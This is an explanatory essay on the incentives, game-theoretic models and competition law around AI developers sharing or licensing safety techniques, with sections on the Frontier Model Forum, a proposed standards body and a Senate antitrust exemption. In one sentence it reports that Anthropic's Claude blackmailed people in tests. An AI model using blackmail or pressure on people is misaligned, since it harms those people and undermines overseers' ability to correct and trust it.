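Monitoring for deception, security practices and many evaluations seem to fit this case, but RLHF does not, because it gives the recipient a better product. A technique that only improves safety can also change the odds of winning if fear of accidents holds the laggard back. If such a technique let the laggard work 20% faster, the leader's chance of winning would fall from 60% to 56%. A leader that cared only about winning without a disaster would refuse to share the technique even if sharing removed a 5% risk of disaster. It would share if doing so cut the risk from 20% to below about 14%.

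Heesen (2017, *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*) argues that scientists often need no contract to share their results. In the model, a project has several stages, and a scientist who completes one can publish it for credit at once or keep it secret to stay ahead on the next. If the early stages earn at least as much credit relative to their difficulty as the later ones, scientists publish each stage as soon as they finish it.

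For example, suppose two equally fast scientists work on a project with two equally hard stages, and one of them has just finished the first. Let *c* be the share of the total credit that the first stage earns. If she publishes, she gets *c* and an even chance of the rest:

$$c+\frac{1-c}{2}$$

If she keeps quiet, half the time she finishes the second stage before her rival finishes the first, and takes all the credit. The other half of the time, her rival publishes the first stage, and she has only an even chance of the second:

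$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1-c}{4}$$

Publishing is better for her if *c*, the first stage's share of the credit, is more than one third. If the stages earn equal credit, she expects 75% of the total by publishing and 62.5% by keeping quiet. If the first stage earns only 10%, she expects 55% by publishing and 72.5% by keeping quiet.

AI developers make most of their money once they have a product to sell, so under Heesen's model they have little reason to publish capability research step by step. Safety research may be different, because researchers get credit and companies gain a reputation for being careful as soon as the work appears. Some developers may therefore publish safety techniques for much the same reasons as academics, without expecting anything from their competitors in return.

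### What keeps an exchange going

In 2019, three researchers at OpenAI, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, listed five conditions under which AI companies would be more likely to cooperate. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* is about how much companies invest in safety, but the conditions also apply to the swap in the two-firm market:

- each firm trusts the other to cooperate;
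- both gain a lot if both cooperate (711 each instead of 544);
- a firm that cooperates alone loses little (it earns 400 instead of 544);
- a firm that takes without giving gains little (it earns 900 instead of 711);
- both do badly if neither cooperates (544 each).

In a single swap, each firm earns more by keeping its technique whatever the other does, so trust alone is not enough to make the swap work. According to the paper, firms that deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to cooperate, because they can build trust and want to avoid retaliation.

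Suppose that a new pair of equally useful techniques replaces the old pair each year, and that a firm that has been cheated never shares again. A firm that cheats gains 189 in the first year and loses 167 in each later year that the exchange would have lasted. Both firms will keep sharing if they think the exchange has at least a 53% chance of surviving from each year to the next.

If cheating goes unnoticed for a year, the cheat gains twice, and the required chance rises to 73%. A developer can test whether a rival's filter works as promised, but would have more trouble noticing that the rival had withheld a training method, because it might not know the method existed. Swaps of filters and test sets should therefore be easier to sustain than swaps of research ideas.

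A shared hazard lowers the required chance, from 53% to 39% if each firm gains 50 a year from having a safer rival. Askell and colleagues also suggest that companies open up gradually, which would reduce the loss from a partner's cheating. If the techniques in the first swap saved 5 per unit instead of 10, a firm whose partner cheated would lose 75 instead of 144.

Their paper leaves open how the number of developers affects cooperation. In this market, the number barely changes the temptation to cheat. If ten firms each contributed a technique that saved 2 per unit, the exchange would need a 55% chance of surviving each year to deter cheating.

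But a large exchange is more likely to break down by accident. If each firm has a 5% chance of failing to deliver in any year, and one failure ends the exchange, two firms have a 90% chance of getting through the year and ten firms have a 60% chance. If each firm's chance of failure were 6%, ten firms would have a 54% chance, just below the 55% they need. A larger group would do better to exclude the firm that failed and continue without it.

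A technique can also spread further when there are more firms. Von Hippel notes that a firm can trade away know-how it got from someone else. This weakens the original owner's bargaining position, but the public would usually benefit from a safety technique spreading this way.

Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder between close competitors, whereas von Hippel's steelmakers preferred to trade with their equals. Both can be right, because equal firms have more to offer each other but also more to gain from cheating if a small lead could decide who wins. Techniques that have little effect on the race are therefore the safest for close competitors to trade.

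OpenAI had already made a more ambitious promise in 2018. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A developer that is behind would normally want something in return for leaving the race.

### Techniques in exchange for restraint

In an example from the previous section, a technique that halved a developer's risk per unit of capability reduced its chance of avoiding disaster from 61% to 47%, because the developer then built a more capable system.

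Suppose the leader offers the technique only if the developer promises not to make its system more capable. The chance of avoiding disaster then rises to 78%. The developer would accept, because its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.56. But it could get 1.89 by taking the technique and breaking the promise.

*The IAEA Solution*, by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager (2022), examines when such a bargain is self-enforcing. In their model, a laggard gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. Both are states, and the discoveries need not relate to safety. The model also leaves out how much each side invests in safety, so it is little help in deciding which safety techniques companies should trade.

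The game has many rounds, and each side's knowledge builds up from one round to the next. A round goes as follows:

1. Each state decides whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, and it may cause an accident that harms both states.
2. If the new discovery takes a state further than anyone has gone before, it may turn out to be the decisive breakthrough. This ends the race, and the winner benefits in every later round at the loser's expense.
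3. If nobody has won, the state that knows more can share as much of its extra knowledge as it likes.

Ordinary discoveries are also useful, and a state benefits more from them when no other state has them. Sharing the leader's knowledge causes no new accidents, because the leader has already tried it out.

Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both go back to what they would have done without it, which may be a permanent race. While the pact lasts, the leader is sure of making the decisive breakthrough, the laggard learns without paying for research, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

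### Why the gap must sometimes be just right

Stafford and Trager find that when the winner stands to gain a lot, the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. The following example uses invented numbers and holds the other gains and losses fixed, although they change with the gap in the full model.

Suppose winning is worth 1,000 more than losing, and let *w* be the laggard's chance of winning if they race. Sharing costs the leader 200 in lost advantage but saves it 50 in damage from the laggard's accidents. The pact also removes the leader's chance of losing, so the leader will sign if

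$$1000\,w>200-50$$

The laggard gains 300 from the shared knowledge, the research it no longer pays for and the accidents it avoids, but gives up its chance of winning. It will sign if

$$1000\,w<300$$

Both sides therefore sign if the laggard's chance of winning is between 15% and 30%. If it were higher, the laggard would rather race, and if it were lower, the leader would not bother to offer a deal.

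Lower stakes can make a pact harder to reach, because the leader has less to fear from losing and so less reason to give anything away. If winning is worth only 250 more than losing, the leader will sign only if the laggard has more than a 60% chance of winning, which no laggard would have.

A large gap is not always a problem. The leader will sign however far behind the laggard is if the laggard's accidents, the shared hazard in this model, would hurt the leader more than sharing would. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a distant laggard may give up without a deal. But if they are worth a lot, there may be no gap at which both sides would sign, because each has too much to gain from doing its own research and keeping the results.

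### Why sharing can work when payment fails

The leader could instead pay the laggard not to compete. If it paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and return to the race. If it paid in instalments, its lead would grow until the laggard was no longer a threat, and it would then stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will return to the race before that point or refuse the deal.

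Sharing discoveries with the laggard, unlike paying it, keeps it close enough to restart the race if the leader cheats. This advantage is greatest when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the decisive breakthrough is far away, because the lead would otherwise grow fast and the agreement has to last a long time.

The same feature makes a failed pact more dangerous. If the agreement unexpectedly collapses after ten years of sharing, the two sides are as close as when they started and could still race. After ten years of payments, the laggard might be too far behind to race. In some cases in the model, payment also works where sharing does not.

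Developers may struggle to get restraint in exchange for safety techniques. A laggard will give up a valuable line of research only for something it wants, such as a cheaper filter or a training method that improves its product. Better protection against theft might not be enough. The techniques that developers lose least by sharing are therefore often the least likely to persuade a laggard to hold back.

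### When cheating is hard to see

Stafford and Trager also find that the pact does not require perfect monitoring. If the laggard does research in secret, it cannot openly use its findings without exposing itself, and an accident would also expose it. It must also pay for that research while the leader is sharing discoveries for free. Cheating is therefore often not worthwhile if the decisive breakthrough is far off, or if accidents are likely or severe. If the breakthrough is close, the laggard has more reason to cheat, and the leader may refuse to sign.

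If the leader can hide its discoveries, the laggard can no longer demand one old discovery for each new one, so the leader has to share on a fixed schedule. This can work, but bad luck can end it. A leader that is two discoveries ahead and owes one a year will have nothing to hand over in the third year if it has found nothing new. The laggard cannot tell whether the leader was unlucky or is cheating, so the pact collapses.

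In each of these versions, only one side is unable to observe the other, and the results come from many numerical cases. Two AI companies that both worked in secret would find it harder to keep an agreement. But the leader would not need to detect every small violation by the laggard, because seriously trying to catch up would require many more researchers and chips, which are hard to hide.

### The nuclear treaty

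The paper takes its title from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes and helps states run them safely. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and all members agreed to help spread peaceful nuclear technology.

The United States and the Soviet Union at first agreed only to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Many other states objected to a permanent division between states with the bomb and states without it. Several of them were close to being able to build one, so the superpowers had reason to listen. From 1967 they revised the draft treaty to promise access to civilian nuclear technology.

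Stafford and Trager think their model fits this case, because the laggards were close enough to building weapons for leaders to offer them a concession, but not so close that they preferred to build the weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that the number of nuclear powers could grow rapidly. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could probably build them.

It is hard to know how much of this is due to the bargain, because many states also had allies that promised to protect them. Critics such as Dane Swango deny that the treaty traded technology for restraint, because the United States had not committed to helping members when it ratified the treaty and also helped some non-members. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was essential to winning over the states that had to give something up.

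There is also evidence that civilian nuclear help made some states more likely to seek weapons, since civilian and weapons programmes use much of the same knowledge. One study that found this also found that states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most suppliers began to make their help conditional on restraint. A developer that wanted to trade safety techniques for restraint would face the same danger with any technique that also made the recipient's systems more capable.

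The bargain served the two superpowers and many of the states that signed, but Stafford and Trager's model leaves out anyone outside a pact. They acknowledge that outsiders could be worse off if a pact delayed a very useful technology, and that a complete ban on the most dangerous research might be better than an agreement that lets the leader continue it.

The treaty also had a clearer subject than an AI pact would. Everyone knew what a nuclear weapon was, and inspectors could look for the materials needed to make one. An AI laggard would have to give up a system that nobody had built yet, and the two sides would first have to agree which research could lead to it.

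## What AI developers share, and what competition law allows

Leading AI developers share test results and data about attacks with each other, but there is little sign that they privately share training methods or filters. Competitors more often get a safety technique because its developer published it.

Competition law may be part of the reason, since it makes companies wary of private agreements with rivals. Developers run a much greater legal risk by agreeing to slow down than by sharing a method, and several current and former officials doubt that sharing a method needs special protection.

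### What developers exchange

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025, the Forum announced an agreement under which members voluntarily share information with each other. The full agreement is not public, and Felstead found very few details of how the sharing works. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it covers safety techniques, or what happens to a member that takes information and gives none.

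The Forum also has an AI Safety Fund, which supports independent research. A common fund is one way to address free-riding. But the Forum's members don't include SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, or any start-ups, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in 2025 and jointly evaluated the alignment of their models. They got test results without either company having to hand over a training method. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the evaluation covered only models that were already public, possibly because the companies feared that work on unreleased models would attract regulators. Test results are more useful before a launch, when a developer can still delay it. Musk proposed in September 2026 that competing developers test one another's models before release,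 according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

*The “Safety” Cartel*, an essay on competition law, states that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also share testing protocols. If so, they are sharing safety techniques, though of a kind that does little to improve a competitor's product.

In April 2026, the three companies were using the Forum to share data about distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The companies want to detect users, especially in China, who distill their models without permission.

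The companies are sharing threat data rather than safety techniques, and they have a commercial reason to do so. US officials have reportedly estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. The public may benefit too, since copied models often lack the original's safeguards. But because the companies themselves gain from the exchange, it is weak evidence that they would help each other when only the public stood to gain.

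Even this exchange is limited. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that antitrust law (the American term for competition law) had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security lists data that would be useful to share, such as account details, network origins and patterns of behaviour.

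The most ambitious plan is a common standards body. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry regulates itself.

The new body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), had not launched by the end of September. The companies hoped to start it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. On 28 September, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) still described it as a plan.

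Reports differ on how far the plan has advanced. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies have already approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser, to be chief executive. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, names several candidates but says the companies have not formally contacted some of them. The companies also have not settled who can join or whether SAFA would test models itself.

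SAFA's planned tasks are to support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out what the developers' voluntary safety promises require, and accredit auditors. None of these would require one developer to share a technique with another. But a demanding standard could spread techniques indirectly if developers could meet it only by adopting better filters or monitors.

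None of these arrangements is known to involve a payment for a safety technique. The closest thing to a paid licence may be Microsoft's deal with OpenAI. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and has rights to intellectual property until 2032 and a revenue-sharing agreement until 2030. Those rights may include safety techniques, but the deal does not price them separately.

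Amazon also owns part of Anthropic. Such stakes reduce what the investor loses by sharing. In the two-firm market, a leader that gives its technique to a laggard whose cost is 40 loses 400. If it owned 27% of the laggard, and the stake did not change how much either firm supplied, it would get back 144 through the laggard's higher profit. But a company with a stake in its rival also has less reason to compete hard, which concerns antitrust lawyers.

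### Whether developers hold safety research back

A developer can publish a technique without an agreement with anyone, so antitrust law does not explain why some safety research stays private. Critics suspect that developers withhold it for commercial reasons.

A developer may withhold safety research to keep a selling point, or to avoid the bad publicity that can follow when research reveals a flaw. Anthropic, for example, drew hostile press coverage after it reported that Claude had blackmailed people in tests. A developer might also hope that regulators will require a technique that only it has. But publishing builds a reputation for safety, and a secret method loses its value once a competitor finds it.

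The most detailed evidence concerns Google DeepMind. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers said the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. These rules apply to generative AI research in general, so it is unclear from them how many safety techniques the company has withheld.

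Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. A former OpenAI policy researcher said that publishing had become harder, particularly for papers that described a problem without offering a solution. But another former employee recalled that the company's Superalignment team, since disbanded, was mostly free to publish. Researchers at Anthropic have said that they are mostly free to publish too, although the company does not publish everything. These are the impressions of a few people, most of them anonymous.

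Developers may have innocent reasons for leaving most of the unpublished work unpublished. Writing a paper takes time that a team could spend on its next experiment, and many results are small improvements. Some findings, such as a jailbreak that still works, would help attackers. Others would help competitors build more capable systems, such as findings on scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise models on tasks that are hard for humans to judge.

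Developers have also published methods with clear commercial value. For example, Anthropic published a paper on Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model with feedback an AI system bases on written principles. A purely commercial developer might have kept the method secret.

The evidence of hoarding is stronger among companies that develop self-driving cars. Sandhaus and colleagues concluded in 2025 that these companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Passengers care a great deal about whether a car will crash, whereas AI customers barely reward work on preventing disasters, so the comparison better fits methods for preventing everyday AI failures.

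### How American courts judge joint research

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat price fixing and dividing markets as illegal *per se*, meaning that they accept no justification for them. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm.

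Courts would probably judge most joint safety research under the rule of reason, asking whether the collaboration stayed close to its stated purpose and whether the firms had designed it to serve their own competitive interests. A fixed-fee licence that lowers prices, as in the two-firm market, would therefore be easier to defend than a royalty that leaves prices unchanged.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) gives joint research some extra protection under antitrust law. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to projects that qualify, and it limits damages to the plaintiff's actual loss, instead of the triple damages a company can otherwise owe.

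The size of the damages can determine whether a developer takes part in a swap of techniques. Suppose the swap would bring each developer 167, as in the earlier example, and a successful lawsuit would establish a loss of 300. The swap is worthwhile only if the chance of losing in court is below 19% when the developer would owe triple damages, or below 56% when it would owe only the actual loss. Legal fees would lower both figures.

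Felstead thinks well-drafted safety projects could qualify under the NCRPA. Just Security replies that the act's notification process suits formal contracts, while safety researchers often need to talk quickly and informally. Engineers at rival steel mills could phone each other, but according to Just Security, the law is too unclear for AI developers' lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts directly.

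These claims come largely from people who want the law to change. The two Just Security contributors developed an earlier legislative proposal and support the current bill. They acknowledge that competitive pressure and personal rivalries also limit cooperation, and a company that does not want to help its competitors may use antitrust law as an excuse.

### The missing guidelines

Companies had more official advice until recently. In 2000, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines described "safety zones" for projects unlikely to harm competition.

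The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they considered them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. He later said it had left millions of businesses "in the dark".

In February 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines. The comment period closed in May, but the agencies have not announced a replacement. The Department of Justice is reportedly considering new guidance, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

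The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, used the inquiry to ask for specific advice on AI safety. The International Center for Law & Economics argued that the harm from legal uncertainty is hard to see because it consists of collaborations that never happen. It also recommended a 25% market-share threshold for research collaborations. If the threshold applied to the partners' combined share, it would probably help small developers more than the leaders.

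New guidelines would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. Companies would know what the federal agencies intended to do, but they could still face private lawsuits and claims under state law. A company can also ask the Department of Justice to review a particular plan, but the answer often takes months. That delay might be acceptable for a joint laboratory, but not for a warning about a jailbreak that attackers are already using.

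### A proposed exemption

Cybersecurity companies once had the same problem. In 2014, the agencies declared that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about attacks, but many remained unsure. Congress then passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts such exchanges from antitrust law. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that this law already covers certain AI safety research, while Just Security argues that it does not cover the new risks. ArcaMax reports that political objections have held up the law's long-term renewal.

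Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a similar exemption for AI in July 2026. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could share information and assistance to deal with six kinds of risk:

- the theft, copying or use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that threatens national security;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
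- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to any of these;
- unauthorised access that could lead to any of these or that benefits one of the four countries.

Assistance includes software, data and staff, so a developer could give a competitor a working monitor or lend out the engineers who built it. The recipient would have to use the assistance for safety and take reasonable steps to limit other uses.

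To qualify for the exemption, companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, and only an insubstantial part of the action could serve any other purpose. Security practices and tests for dangerous abilities would probably qualify, but RLHF might not, because it also improves the product. A filter that stopped a chatbot from giving wrong legal advice would not address a listed risk, so companies sharing it would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law.

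Selling a technique under the exemption could also be awkward. The bill does not protect exchanges of price or cost information, but firms negotiating a licence need some idea of how much the technique would save the buyer. If they agreed on a royalty, the seller would also need the buyer's sales figures. A seller seeking a profit might struggle to show that its only purpose was safety. The exemption therefore seems better suited to exchanging techniques for free than to the licences economists have modelled.

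The bill's prospects are unclear. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Congress had folded it into the annual defence bill, as Claims Journal reported on 15 September. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured the exemption earlier in the year, before further negotiations. In any case, Congress was unlikely to pass AI legislation before the end of 2026.

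### Sharing a method and agreeing to slow down

An agreement to slow down is legally much riskier than an agreement to share a method. If developers jointly delay their most capable models, a court could treat the delay as a restriction on output, which is one of the main practices the Sherman Act prohibits. The NCRPA would not help them, because it excludes agreements that restrict output.

The two-firm market shows why courts distrust such agreements. When both firms have a cost of 20, they sell 53.3 units in total and earn 711 each. If they agreed to sell only 40 units, the price would rise from 46.7 to 60 and each firm would earn 800. Customers would lose 622 and the firms together would gain 178, so society would lose 444. Agreeing to develop a product more slowly is different from agreeing to sell less of it, but it would also harm customers, who would have to wait longer for better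 products.

The restriction could still be worthwhile for society if it made a disaster less likely. If a disaster would cost 50,000, the agreement would only have to cut its probability by 0.9 percentage points. But the firms would profit from the agreement whether or not the danger was real, so their willingness to sign isn't evidence that the danger is real. Courts have been reluctant to accept public safety as a justification for restricting competition, according to Just Security.

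Felstead describes a proposed scheme in which a developer would tell its competitors when a model failed a safety test, and all of them would stop work on similar models until they had dealt with the danger. The developers could probably defend the warning as an exchange of safety information, but the joint halt could break the law.

OpenAI's promise to help a safety-conscious competitor that comes close to building AGI raises the same problem. OpenAI is free to decide on its own to stop competing. But it would presumably need the other developer's consent to help, and a court could see the result as an agreement to limit competition.

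Some plans are hard to classify as either sharing or slowing down. Developers might want to offer new models only to trusted customers at first, so that Chinese companies have less chance to distil them. A developer that did this alone would achieve little if a competitor sold a comparable model to everyone. Acting together, developers might protect all their models, but they would also be restricting sales.

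Under separate rules in the U.S. Senate bill, companies could agree to delay or limit AI development only after giving the Department of Justice written notice of the risk and the planned restrictions. The government could ask a court to stop any plan that was likely to increase the listed risks overall. The notices would stay confidential, which would protect sensitive details but could leave customers and excluded competitors unaware of the agreement.

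### Whether safety cooperation could become a cartel

In his September 2026 proposal to slow AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let leading developers coordinate on safety standards. Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to coordinate on safety.

The two positions may be compatible. Lehane compared the talks to the airline industry, where companies help each other with safety. That comparison fits sharing incident reports and methods, but Amodei also wanted developers to slow down. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that joint commitments to do so raise significant antitrust issues. According to Lawfare, Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A promise that depends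 on what competitors do looks more like an agreement than an independent decision.

AI companies had also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

Officials have mostly been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an exemption at the same time, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Department of Justice's antitrust division, said genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. Developers might learn more about the law by bringing him specific plans to share techniques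 than by having another general debate.

Critics worry that safety cooperation could turn into a cartel. *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that the leading developers cooperate in the same areas where they compete. A company that helps set the safety threshold for a type of model also influences when its competitors can release theirs. This can happen even if the company is sincere, since it may honestly prefer a test that its own models pass.

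Members of Project Glasswing share technical information and use Anthropic's Mythos model, which outsiders cannot access, to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. According to an April 2026 analysis on the website ProMarket, this arrangement could violate the Sherman Act, and AI companies have a record of exaggerating security risks to justify restricting access.

SAFA has prompted similar fears. 李 reports that some people in the industry think it could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, who might have little say in its standards. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and argues that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Meta competes with SAFA's founders, so he too has a commercial interest.

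The cartel objection is strongest against joint slowdowns and standards that only a few companies write. It is weaker against sharing a technique, which normally helps a competitor supply a better or cheaper product. But a private exchange can still harm firms outside it. In the earlier licensing example, the third firm lost almost all its profit. Publishing the technique avoids this problem because every competitor can use it, and publishing requires no antitrust exemption.

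### The European position

European rules also recognise that competitors can benefit the public by doing research together. Felstead quotes a 2023 European Commission regulation saying that joint or paid-for research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills, assets or activities. Two developers whose safety methods have different weaknesses would fit that description better than a leader and a laggard with little to offer.

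The EU's AI Act also reduces the need for private agreements. It requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate the models, reduce their risks and report on them. Developers that must all meet these requirements do not need each other's promises to do so, though they may still want each other's techniques.
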